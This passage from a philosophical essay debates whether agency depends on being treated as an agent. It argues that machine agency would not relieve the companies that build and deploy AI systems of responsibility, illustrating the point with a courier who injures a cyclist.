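Timaite and Castelle also claim more generally that agency is not a property of an individual. On their view, something becomes an agent when others treat it as one and hold it to account, and this varies between societies. They are right that people have to decide whom to hold accountable, and that companies have an interest in the decision. But agency cannot consist only in being treated as an agent, because whoever treats a machine as an agent is already acting. For much the same reason, not everything can get its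 identity from an observer.

Jaeger concludes that responsibility lies with us because we are the ones with agency, and asks why we would hand that responsibility to a machine that has no agency. It would be safer not to make human responsibility depend on the premise that machines lack agency.

If a machine's agency relieved its makers of responsibility, a company could escape blame by showing that its product was an agent. We do not accept that excuse elsewhere. A courier who knocks down a cyclist while rushing a delivery is an agent, but the employer may still have to pay. This is true even if the courier is also to blame, because one person's guilt does not reduce another's, as when two people rob a bank together. So even if machines one day understood their actions well enough to share responsibility for them, the people who built and deployed them could still be fully responsible for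 their own part.
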